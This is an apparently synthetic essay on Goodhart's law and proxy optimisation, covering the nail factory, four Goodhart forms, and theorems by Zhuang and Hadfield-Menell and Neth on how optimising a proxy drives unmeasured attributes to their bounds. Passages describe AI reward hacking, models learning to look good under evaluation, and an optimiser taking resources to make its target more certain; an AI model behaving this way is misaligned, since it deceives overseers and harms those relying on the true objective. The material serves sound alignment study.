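# How Proxy Optimisation Produces Hidden Side Effects: The Role of the Search Process and Constraints

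## Proxies, side effects and the four forms of Goodhart's law

Proxy optimisation is the pursuit of a goal through something easier to measure. Schools use test scores in place of learning, and engineers train AI systems on a numerical reward that stands in for good behaviour. The measure usually tracks the goal well enough at first. But efforts to raise it also change things it doesn't capture, and a high score may eventually stop being good evidence of progress towards the goal. Goodhart's law is the usual name for this tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once it becomes a target.

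The standard illustration is a nail factory. In a 1976 paper, later reprinted in a journal, the social scientist Donald Campbell (2011) drew on the literature about Soviet industrial planning to describe how factories responded to different targets. A nail factory judged by the weight of its output made the largest nails, and one judged by the number of nails made the smallest, because those were the easiest to make. Both targets left the economy with too many nails that nobody needed and too few of the ones that people did. Campbell called his evidence on indicators "predominantly anecdotal", and a well-known Soviet cartoon showed a giant nail hanging from a crane, so the factory works better as a model than as a historical case.

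When a factory earns its bonus by the number of nails it makes, the true objective is what the designer of the scheme cares about, a supply of nails that builders can use. The proxy is the measurable quantity that the factory optimises instead, the number of nails. Size and strength are unmeasured attributes, which matter to the designer but are not part of the proxy. A side effect is a change in an unmeasured attribute caused by optimising the proxy.

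The factory's feasible set contains all the outcomes that its resources, the laws of physics and the permitted actions allow. Its cost function specifies how much steel or effort each outcome uses. The cost function explains why a target of more nails leads to smaller nails. If large nails took less steel and labour than small ones, the same target would produce large nails. Campbell reports a similar case in an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. The rating counted every placement equally, so the staff favoured easy cases because they took less effort.

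The last ingredient is the search process, the procedure that picks outcomes by their proxy score. A manager might change the size of the nails a little at a time, or draw up a hundred production plans and keep the one that yields the most nails. Optimisation pressure is how hard the process pushes for a higher proxy score, measured, for example, by the number of plans it compares.

### Where optimisation ends and how it gets there

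Which unmeasured attributes will change when we optimise a given proxy, and in which direction? Does the answer depend only on the proxy, or also on the feasible set, the cost function, the starting point and the search process?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the effects of optimising a proxy depend on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment. The paper considers policies, meaning rules for choosing actions. A positive correlation between a proxy and a target in some reference set of situations does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy value also has the highest expected target value. Stronger optimisation does not always hurt the target either. The paper's list of factors omits the search process, which can safely be left out for one class of problems.

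Suppose that one outcome in the feasible set has a higher proxy score than all the others. A perfect optimiser, one that always finds the highest score available, must reach that outcome, whether it checks every possibility or climbs uphill. The outcome includes a particular size and strength of nail, so the proxy and the feasible set together determine the side effects of the final outcome.

The argument holds only if there is a single winner and the optimiser is perfect. In the table below, which uses invented figures, a factory has 1,000 kilograms of steel a month and three plans to choose from.

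| Plan | Steel per nail | Worth of one nail to builders | Nails per month if steel is the only limit | Nails per month if the machine also stops at 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large nails | 20 g | 0.20 roubles | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Medium nails | 5 g | 0.50 roubles | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Small nails | 1 g | 0.005 roubles | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |

When steel is the only limit, small nails give the highest count, so every perfect optimiser makes them. If the machine can make at most 200,000 nails, medium and small nails tie, and the result depends on the search process. A manager who starts with large nails and shrinks them for as long as the count rises will stop at medium. A manager who starts with small nails has no reason to change. Someone who breaks ties by saving steel makes small nails, and someone who tosses a coin makes either. All of them maximise the proxy, but the month's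 output is worth 100,000 roubles if the nails are medium and 1,000 if they are small.

Imperfect search affects the outcome even when one option scores highest. If steel is again the only limit, a manager who starts with large nails and has time for only one change ends up with medium ones, which leaves the builders better off. A search can also get stuck. If medium nails jam the machine so that only 40,000 come out, a manager who tries only the neighbouring size, and keeps a change only if the count goes up, will stay with large nails, although small ones would give twenty times the count.

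Assessing a proxy involves asking where optimisation would end if carried to its limit and what happens on the way. Real optimisers mostly stop before the limit. Exact ties between plans may be rare in a large feasible set, but near-ties have a similar effect. For example, a search that accepts any nail count within one per cent of the maximum may have thousands of plans to choose from, which produce very different nails.

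### Side effects and reward hacking

A side effect need not be harmful. If steel is the only limit, switching from large to medium nails raises the value of the month's output from 10,000 roubles to 100,000, while switching from medium to small cuts it to 5,000. The proxy is the same in both switches and the unmeasured attribute, size, falls each time, but only the first switch benefits builders. In the causal model of the factory in the essay *Constructing Goodhart*, shrinking a mould that is too big likewise improves both the number and the size of the nails.

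Reward hacking is a narrower idea. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal objective without achieving what its designer intended, and people call it reward hacking when the objective is a reward, the numerical score that a learning system receives for its behaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy strictly lowers expected performance under the true reward. Under this definition, harm to one attribute is not reward hacking unless expected performance falls overall. For example, if a factory makes slightly weaker nails but many more of them, and builders gain on balance, the weaker nails are a harmful side effect but not a case of reward hacking.

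The converse almost holds. If the true objective falls while the count rises, and extra nails of the same kind never do any harm, then some unmeasured attribute must have got worse. The exception is when too much of the measured thing is itself bad, such as so many nails that they bury the warehouse.

Reward hacking can also be hard to notice. According to the same survey, it rarely appears as a collapse in task performance in large AI models. Early in training, high proxy reward goes with real quality, but the model later learns to look good under evaluation without meeting the underlying objective.

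### Where the law came from

The law takes its name from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who stated it at a conference in Sydney in July 1975; a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography lists the paper in a volume the bank published in 1976. Central banks had begun to use the money supply to guide policy, each choosing the monetary aggregate that had so far had the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the aggregates the banks had chosen looked worst affected, according to a first-person account under Goodhart's name that a blog posted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). Goodhart commented that even a steady-looking statistical pattern usually breaks down when someone uses it "for control purposes". The account describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) suggests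 that Campbell had reached a similar idea through the study of social statistics, apparently earlier. In Campbell's version, the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell worried about people exploiting a measure, whereas Goodhart was describing an inference that fails when the rules change. The wording that most people now quote came later. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern turned this into "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities.

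These slogans leave open whether a bad measure is merely uninformative or does damage, and they give no mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, building on an earlier list by Garrabrant. It considers a system with many possible states, each with a true value G and a proxy value M. The optimiser, called a "regulator", has incomplete knowledge of G, so it accepts only states in which M is at least some threshold. A higher threshold means more optimisation pressure. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse. The four forms are regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, and several often occur at once.

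### Regressional Goodhart

In the regressional form, the proxy M equals the true objective G plus noise X, so selecting for a high M also selects for a high X. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the taxonomy, gives basketball as its example. Height helps a player, but the best player is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

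The shortfall is easiest to calculate when the proxy score is the sum of the true value G and noise X, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. Because G and X have the same distribution and contribute equally to the sum, they have the same expected value given a proxy score of m. Those expected values must add up to m, so each is m/2. An outcome that scores 10 therefore has an expected true value of 5 and expected noise of 5.

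Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to unequal variances and to noise that correlates with the goal. If the goal has variance a, the noise has variance b and their covariance is c, then among outcomes that score above a high threshold m, the expected goal approaches (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times m. With zero covariance, this fraction is one half when the variances are equal, as before, and four fifths when the goal has four times the variance of the noise.

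As the threshold rises, the expected true value rises too, because it is half the expected score, but the correlation between G and M among the surviving outcomes falls towards zero. With both variances equal to one and no covariance, the correlation is about 0.71 over all outcomes and, by Majka and El-Mhamdi's limiting formula, about 0.14 among those that score above 10. The measure therefore stops being a good measure in Strathern's sense, but maximising it is still the right thing to do. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of the law and reserve "strong" for cases where pushing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that this can happen if the errors have heavier tails than the goal.

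*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) recommends a Bayes estimate, which can at least prevent the disappointment by pulling each score towards typical values to allow for noise. This often leaves the choice itself unchanged, since a score of 20 is still higher than a score of 10 after both have shrunk by half. But the paper also gives an example where it improves the choice. The true value is normal with variance 1, and the measurement is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A raw score of 9 then almost certainly means a true value of −1, and a raw score of −8 means a true value of 2. Ranking by raw score puts the worse candidate first, whereas the Bayes estimate removes nearly all the noise. However, a Bayes estimate is often too hard to compute, and it is only as trustworthy as its assumptions.

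The regressional form depends on how large the proxy's error is relative to how much the true objective varies across the feasible set. The search process matters mainly through the pressure it applies. The error term X need not come from measurement. If a test score is the sum of knowledge and test-taking skill, a college that admits the top scorers selects for both. The selection for test-taking skill is a side effect, and the proxy determines its direction.

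*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether this form should count as Goodhart's law, because the proxy was imperfect before anyone optimised it and is no worse at the upper end, apart from the fall in correlation that usually comes with a narrower range. Manheim and Garrabrant treat this form as the most fundamental, because it affects every inexact measure. The objection seems right about the damage done. When the noise is independent and normal, the result of selection is worse than the score suggested, but not worse than the result of no selection at all.

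### Extremal Goodhart

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes outcomes into a region where the old relation between proxy and objective no longer holds. In MIRI's example, height predicts basketball ability over the ordinary range but not at the extreme. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal Goodhart can occur. The model behind the proxy may be too simple, as when someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the data, and selection then favours values where those terms are large. Or the system itself may behave differently beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so the relation engineers learned between measured wind speed and damage no longer holds.

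A limit on which outcomes are possible can also produce the effect, even when the learned relation has no error. Suppose the proxy and the true objective are both normal with mean zero and variance one, their correlation is 0.8, and no outcome can lie outside a circle of radius 5 around the average. Someone draws outcomes at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. At first, more draws improve both quantities: an outcome with a proxy score of 3 has a true value of about 2.4 on average. At a proxy score of roughly 3.9, the typical outcome reaches the edge of the circle, with a true value near 3.1. Beyond that, a higher proxy score forces the true value down, and at the highest possible score, 5, the true value is zero.

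The correlation determined most of the path, but the boundary determined the endpoint. Random drawing would need many trillions of draws to come close to that endpoint, so the path matters more to anyone who actually searches this way. Extremal Goodhart depends on the feasible set and on a proxy calibrated in a different part of it from the endpoint. The search process determines whether the optimiser gets that far. Demski and Garrabrant find this form especially worrying because weak optimisation may give no sign of it.

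*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents two theorems about an agent that maximises the expected value of a proxy reward. In the paper's model, a sufficiently capable agent brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. Yet for any positive number of bits, there is some proxy with which an agent of sufficiently limited capability improves on the present level of performance. The paper calls this result Goldilocks' law. It guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the proxy a designer has is suitable.

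### Causal Goodhart

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the objective are correlated, but the action that raises the proxy does nothing for the objective. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, umbrellas are correlated with rain, but carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.

The action can break the connection at different points. A teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking skills acts on a shared cause of their scores on two different tests. Manheim and Garrabrant expect the two sets of scores to correlate less afterwards, because the remaining differences come from other sources. An action can also change an intermediate step. If an inspector measures production by counting the nails in a warehouse, a manager can buy nails elsewhere and put them there. Someone can also change the measure directly, as a teacher does by altering grades.

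This can happen without any false belief. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a planner who uses a correct model of the wind to place windmills. If the planner builds enough of them in one area, the windmills change the wind, and the earlier relationship no longer applies. An extreme intervention can therefore do less good than a moderate one.

Whether causal Goodhart occurs depends on which actions the feasible set permits and on whether the search process selects among existing candidates or intervenes to change them. A club that selects existing players by height gets players who are somewhat worse than their height suggests. If a club instead gives its players platform shoes, their measured height increases but their ability does not. Both clubs use the same proxy, but only the second shows causal Goodhart, because a process that only compares existing candidates never produces such an increase.

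### Adversarial Goodhart

In the adversarial form, other agents with their own goals respond to the proxy. This form is closest to Campbell's concerns, and his paper gives several cases. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors who were paid for raising pupils' scores on an achievement test taught the answers to specific questions on it. Police departments under pressure to solve more crimes made deals with burglars, who got lighter sentences the more unsolved burglaries they confessed to. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell's source for this, believed that many of the confessions were false.

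Manheim and Garrabrant separate two situations. In one, the regulator offers the agent no incentive, but the agent exploits the regulator's selection anyway. Suppose the regulator's measure is the regulator's goal plus an unrelated quantity X, which averages zero. The agent knows this and selects in advance for states where the product of X and the agent's own goal is high. Over all states, this product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal. But the regulator then keeps only the states with a high measure. X tends to be high in those states, so a larger product tends to go with a larger value of the agent's goal, and the regulator's selection ends up serving the agent.

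In the other situation the regulator pays for the proxy. The usual example is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India that may not be true. In the story, the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and there were more cobras than before. The breeders were adversaries who found a way the authorities had not considered to raise the count of dead cobras, so the damage came through a causal route.

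The case of the breeders is relevant to a second complaint in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, that the "adversarial" category is too broad and is defined in terms of agents, while the others are defined in terms of statistics. Manheim replied that every failure with several agents could also happen with a single agent, and that misaligned goals or poor coordination cause it. On that view, the adversarial form is less a separate mechanism than a reason to expect the regressional, extremal and causal ones. It depends on the proxy, since the other agents must know or guess it, and on the actions open to them, since these can add outcomes to the feasible set after the regulator has chosen the measure. The search process can also matter, because Demski and Garrabrant argue that any sufficiently large and rich space of candidates is bound to contain some that follow adversarial strategies,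 so a broad enough search can find an adversary that nobody put there.

They also suggest that the four forms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. This is a rule of thumb without experimental support, and the umbrella example shows that causal mistakes need hardly any optimisation. Still, it is a reason to distrust a proxy tested only under weak optimisation, since extremal and adversarial failures may not have had the chance to occur.

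## What a fixed budget does to unmeasured attributes

In the nail factory, more nails meant smaller nails because all the nails were made from the same 1,000 kilograms of steel. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described a more general version of the problem in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org. If an outcome has n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, a system that optimises the objective "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result may be highly undesirable if we care about one of those variables.

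The word "often" leaves open when this happens. According to *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, extreme values are certain when the objective is linear and the feasible set is a convex polygon, by the fundamental theorem of linear programming. This overstates the theorem, which guarantees only that at least one of the best points is a corner. If x and y can each take any value from 0 to 1 and the objective is to maximise x, then every point with x = 1 is optimal, whatever the value of y. Because y has no effect on how large x can be, maximising x does not push y towards an extreme value.

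In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a case where the variables do compete, because they all draw on the same budget.

### The model

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that matters to the designer. A utility function turns the list into a single number, the state's value under the true objective. This function is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so more of any attribute is better when the rest stay the same.

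A cost function, also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, determines which states are within the budget. Each attribute has a lower bound. The feasible set contains every state that is within the budget and has no attribute below its bound.

The proxy is a continuous function of only some of the attributes and strictly increases with each of them. The rest are unmeasured. The optimiser, which the paper calls a robot, starts from a feasible state and changes the world gradually without leaving the feasible set. In the long run it brings the proxy to its highest feasible value, or raises it indefinitely if there is no highest value. The basic model assumes nothing else about the path the optimiser takes.

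The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. User attention and interface space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers choose A + B as the proxy. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero.

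### Why unmeasured attributes fall to their lower bounds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its lower bound in that state. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that the optimiser has settled on a state with the highest feasible proxy score, but that an unmeasured attribute, such as diversity, is still above its lower bound.
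2. Reduce diversity slightly, keeping it above the bound. The proxy does not depend on diversity, so the score stays the same.
3. Cost is strictly increasing in diversity, so the new state is cheaper and some of the budget is free.
4. Spend the free budget on a measured attribute, such as revenue. Cost is continuous, so some small increase in revenue is affordable.
5. The proxy is strictly increasing in revenue, so the score is now higher than the supposed maximum. This is impossible, so diversity must have been at its lower bound.

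In the example, diversity and well-being both end at zero, which leaves the whole budget for revenue and engagement. Their sum is highest when they are equal, at √50 (about 7.07) each. The proxy and true utility are then both about 14.1.

The theorem also covers some cases where several outcomes tie for the highest proxy score. If the budget instead limited the plain sum of the four attributes to 20, every state with A + B = 20 would get the top score. The search process would determine how the 20 is divided between revenue and engagement, but diversity and well-being would be zero in all of these states.

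Step 4 of the proof fails for the nail factory whose machine stopped at 200,000 nails, because the factory could not use the steel it saved on smaller nails to make more of them. The proof requires that a designer's attributes can be freely traded against each other within the budget, which is not true of many real attributes.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, complained that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work". The reviewer restated Theorem 1 roughly as follows: if moving in one direction always makes more utility available from the others, an optimal agent will move as far as possible in that direction. This describes the proof fairly and helps to show which proxies the theorem leaves out, including quotas.

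Suppose a widget factory scores best when it makes exactly 15 widgets. Once it has made them, it has no use for more budget, and Theorem 1 does not apply. But *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that the problem can return if output is uncertain. If the score is −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets, then the expected score is −(variance of w) − (average of w − 15)². Even if ordinary production gets the average right, reducing the variance still raises the expected score, for instance through spare capacity or control over suppliers. An optimiser could therefore keep taking resources from other uses to make its 15 widgets more certain.

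### The same endpoint by different routes

Theorem 1 describes the final state and doesn't depend on true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving the unmeasured attributes to their bounds may not be suboptimal. We need to know the starting state to tell whether the designer gains or loses, and the path from there to the final state to tell what happens in between.

Suppose the recommender starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6. This matches the paper's starting point, a random or chronological ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being. The table shows one possible route from there.

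| State (A, B, C, D) | Sum of squares | Proxy, A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 6, 6) | 90 | 6 | 18 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 100 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 100 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimiser has unspent budget, so it can raise revenue and engagement without changing anything else. Once the budget is used up, it has to reduce one attribute to raise another. Because budget use depends on the squares of the attributes, a small cut in diversity allows a revenue gain C/A times as large. In the second row this ratio is about 1.6, so the trade raises true utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the best feasible state, the ratio is 1. At (7, 7, 1, 1) it is only a seventh, but the trade still raises the proxy.

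Most of the harm on this route comes near the end. True utility falls back to its starting value of 18 only when the proxy reaches about 13.4, or 94% of its maximum. Giving up the last two units of diversity and well-being adds only 0.14 to the proxy score.

An optimiser could also begin by destroying diversity and well-being, which would leave the state at (3, 3, 0, 0) and true utility at 6. It can then raise revenue and engagement until it reaches the same endpoint, where true utility is 14.1. The proxy never falls, and a tiny increase in revenue during the destruction would make it rise throughout. After the initial damage, the proxy and true utility rise together, so a designer who started watching at that point would think the proxy was working perfectly.

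Whether the final state is an improvement depends on the starting point. From (1, 1, 5, 5), where true utility is 12, the same final state is a gain of 2.1. Diversity and well-being still fall to zero, which is harmful in itself, but revenue and engagement start so low that their gains outweigh these losses. Under the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, optimising the proxy is reward hacking from (3, 3, 6, 6) but not from (1, 1, 5, 5).

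### When the loss has no limit

Lower bounds of zero limit the damage in the recommender example. Theorem 2 covers much lower bounds. It uses the condition that, for every level of true utility u, the set of states that are within budget and have a true utility of at least u is compact, ignoring the lower bounds. Under this condition, changing the world in any one direction will eventually exceed the budget or bring true utility below u.

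Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that compactness is equivalent to a guarantee of unlimited loss. The guarantee covers any utility level u, any proxy that omits at least one attribute, and any unmeasured attribute. If that attribute's lower bound is low enough, complete optimisation of the proxy ends with true utility at or below u. The guarantee is slightly weaker when the proxy has no maximum, because true utility may then rise above u as long as it keeps returning to u or below.

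*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes. True utility is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty, and the proxy is x alone. A state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. True utility is highest at x = y = 3.32, where it equals 6.64. If y cannot go below zero, optimising the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. With a lower bound of −1 on y, x reaches 4.29 and true utility falls to 3.29. With a lower bound of −10, x is 4.32 and true utility is −5.68. Lowering y can never raise x above about 4.32, so true utility falls without limit as the bound on y is lowered.

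The proof that compactness leads to this result resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that some state has the highest proxy score among all feasible states with a true utility of at least u. If the lower bound is low enough, the unmeasured attribute can be reduced further in that state, and the freed budget can go to a measured one. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any state with a true utility of at least u, so an optimiser that reaches the maximum proxy score must end up with a true utility below u.

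Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as an instance of Theorem 2, but its cost function, a sum of squares, increases with each attribute only while the attributes are non-negative. Below zero, further cuts in diversity would use up budget instead of freeing it. The example supports Theorem 1 with bounds of zero, and it shows true utility rising and then falling, but the cost function would have to change before the example could show unlimited loss.

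Neth also gives an example without compactness. Suppose x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Lowering x by one unit always allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. If x can fall to −100, y can reach 105, and true utility is then 110. Here a lower bound on x, the unmeasured attribute, makes the designer worse off because it limits how much x can be exchanged for y.

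The two examples differ in whether trades become less worthwhile. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra true utility from a small increase, divided by the extra cost. They proved that compactness holds when three conditions hold together:

- Each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and it tends towards zero.
- Utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
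- The cost of a further unit of any attribute never falls below some fixed positive amount.

They conclude that overoptimisation happens "regardless of the optimization algorithm". Given compactness and low enough bounds, this is true of the endpoint, because the definition of an optimiser requires it to bring the proxy to its maximum. A search that gets stuck or runs out of time does not meet this definition. On the route in the table, any search that stopped before the proxy reached 13.4 would leave the designer no worse off than at the start.

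### Wasteful and efficient optimisers

The search process matters more in the second half of the paper, where a human can intervene. At regular intervals, the human looks at the results so far, then either gives the optimiser a proxy or switches it off. Switching it off immediately always avoids the harm, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask how much benefit the human can get before having to switch it off.

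For the worst possible optimiser, the guaranteed benefit is zero. In Proposition 3, the optimiser raises a measured attribute at a tiny rate, ε, while lowering an unmeasured attribute at the enormous rate 1/ε. In a recommender, this could mean wiping out diversity for almost no extra revenue. The proxy rises, as required, but however short the time before the human can intervene, true utility falls if ε is small enough, so the only way to be sure of avoiding a loss is never to run the optimiser.

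Real optimisers may be less destructive, so the paper introduces an efficient one. An efficient optimiser moves to a state only if it could not have scored at least as high on the proxy while changing some attribute less and no other attribute more. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the paper's supplementary material, says more simply that the robot may reduce unmeasured attributes in pursuit of the proxy, but not purposelessly.

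This rules out the route from (3, 3, 6, 6) through (3, 3, 0, 0). An efficient optimiser must use all the spare budget before it takes anything from diversity or well-being, and it must put whatever it takes into revenue or engagement. The route in the table meets both requirements.

With efficiency, Theorem 3 gives a local guarantee when true utility is concave, cost is convex and both are smooth. The human builds the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the current state, and defines it as true utility with all other attributes frozen at their current values. Within some region around the current state, every efficient move that raises the proxy then also raises true utility, because the optimiser shifts budget from attributes where it does less good to attributes where it does more. Over short distances, this gain outweighs any error from treating the sensitivities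 as constant.

In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. At (3, 3, 6, 6), this is 1/6 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so A + B is the right proxy. At (7, 7, 1, 1), it is 1/14 for revenue and engagement and 1/2 for the others. Starting there, even an efficient optimiser that wasted nothing would do harm from its first step if it pursued A + B, because that proxy favours the wrong trades. An efficient optimiser that pursued C + D would do good.

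### Holding attributes fixed or changing the proxy

Suppose instead that the optimiser leaves every unmeasured attribute unchanged. The human can again define the proxy as true utility with those attributes held at their initial values. The proxy then equals true utility in every state the optimiser can reach, so a higher proxy score always means higher true utility.

From (3, 3, 6, 6), such an optimiser would spend the spare budget and stop at (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), with a true utility of 19.5. This is a little below the best feasible value but well above the 14.1 that the unrestricted optimiser reaches. From (1, 1, 5, 5) it would do better, ending at (5, 5, 5, 5) with a true utility of 20, because diversity and well-being happen to start at their ideal levels.

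Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. A general penalty for changing the world is a similar approach that doesn't require listing them. One of the NeurIPS reviewers objected more fundamentally that keeping attributes constant may be undesirable even where it is possible. If a tree is growing in the environment and its height is not part of the proxy, the robot has to keep cutting the tree to hold its height fixed. The reviewer concluded that keeping attributes constant suits only a static environment where only the robot causes change.

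The other remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. If the optimiser is efficient, the human can choose a new set of the most sensitive attributes at each interval. Each proxy is reliable only within some region, so the optimiser must not be able to leave that region before the next update. A faster optimiser therefore needs more frequent updates. Flo, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even if every change to the world is reversible.

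The guarantee can stop applying before the recommender reaches the best state. Suppose the proxy may include two attributes and the recommender is at (4, 4, 4, 6). Three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so no pair has strictly higher sensitivity than the rest. True utility is 18 and could still rise to 20, but Theorem 3 does not identify a safe proxy.

Combining the two remedies solves this problem. At each update, the human includes only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute in the proxy, and the optimiser holds the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this converges to the best feasible state. Starting from (3, 3, 6, 6), the human could first choose revenue and diversity. The optimiser would set both to 5.24, raising true utility from 18 to 19.49. A second proxy, with engagement and well-being, would set both to 4.74 and raise true utility to 19.97.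 Two more proxies, revenue with engagement and then diversity with well-being, would bring all four attributes to 5.

However, the human has to measure all four attributes during the process, and to know how much each one matters and how much of the budget it uses. The NeurIPS reviewer who described the growing tree objected that someone who knew the true utility function could use it as the proxy. Neth makes the same criticism, since the difficulty of measuring true utility was the reason for using a proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the optimiser must also leave the human free to change its objective.

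Neth suggests a less demanding strategy, which is to run the optimiser until true utility starts to fall, then stop it and look for a better proxy. The person running it needs only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. On the route in the table, this strategy would stop the recommender at the best state. On the route that destroys diversity and well-being first, it would stop the recommender almost immediately, with no gain and perhaps considerable damage, depending on how quickly the person reacted. Neth adds that harm may take time to appear, and that a fall in true utility may have another cause, such as a natural disaster.

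### Better conditions for proxy failure

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for concluding from it that optimisation is harmful. One problem is that compactness is too weak to guarantee harm. The example with 2^x + 2^y at most 20 satisfies it, but if we start at (2, 2) with lower bounds of zero, optimising x raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. Theorem 2 shows that optimisation would be harmful if the lower bounds were low enough, but not that they are that low.

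In another respect compactness is too strong, because it excludes any utility function that has a lower bound. Suppose we keep the same two attributes and the same budget, but pass x + y through a sigmoid function, which maps every number into the range from 0 to 1 and preserves their order. The best feasible state is still (3.32, 3.32), and optimising x still leads to the same corner. But compactness now fails, because every feasible state has a true utility of at least zero and these states extend without limit in the negative directions. A condition for harmful optimisation should not depend on whether utility can fall without limit.

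Neth proposes two replacements. The first, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmeasured attribute is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, a state that maximises the proxy has every unmeasured attribute at its lower bound, so it cannot maximise true utility. Neth compares this condition to bargaining, where the best agreement does not usually leave every unrepresented party with nothing.

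Minimal Balance can fail when increasing the unmeasured attribute uses up too much of the budget. Neth gives a case in which true utility is x + 2y, x is unmeasured and the budget requires 2^(x+3) + 2^y to be at most 20. Raising x uses so much of the budget that the best choice is to leave x at zero and use the rest of the budget on y. Optimising the proxy y alone therefore gives the best feasible outcome, even though x is also valuable.

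Actual Balance is a stronger condition that compares the endpoint with the starting point. It requires that some unmeasured attribute starts above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its bound is worse than the start. When the condition holds, Theorem 1 implies that complete optimisation leaves the designer worse off than doing nothing. In the recommender example, the best state with zero diversity has the other three attributes at 5.77 and a true utility of 17.3. The start at (3, 3, 6, 6) is better, so Actual Balance holds. It does not hold for a start at (1, 1, 5, 5), and optimisation from there helps.

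Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. If the recommender starts at (4, 4, 4, 4), true utility is 16. Some states with zero diversity are better than that, and so are some with zero well-being, so Actual Balance fails. But the optimiser drives both attributes to zero, and the highest true utility it can then reach is 14.1. Harm follows from a weaker condition, that the starting state is better than every feasible state in which all the unmeasured attributes are at their bounds.

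Neth's conditions also require less precise information about value. Compactness can still hold after a change in utility's scale or zero point, but the sigmoid example shows that it can fail when the utility levels take new values in the same order. Actual Balance depends only on how the states rank from worst to best, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best.

Neth measures the harm with two kinds of proxy loss. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting point minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum. For the recommender, ideal loss is 20 − 14.1, or about 5.9. Actual loss is about 3.9 when the starting point is (3, 3, 6, 6) and about −2.1, a gain, when it is (1, 1, 5, 5).

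Ideal loss helps to decide whether a better measure is worth developing. If the effort of discovering and maximising true utility would use up less than 5.9 units of utility, the designer should do that instead of optimising A + B to the limit. The calculation is simplest when the proxy has a single best state. If several states tie, Neth suggests using the one with the lowest true utility, which gives the largest loss the search could produce.

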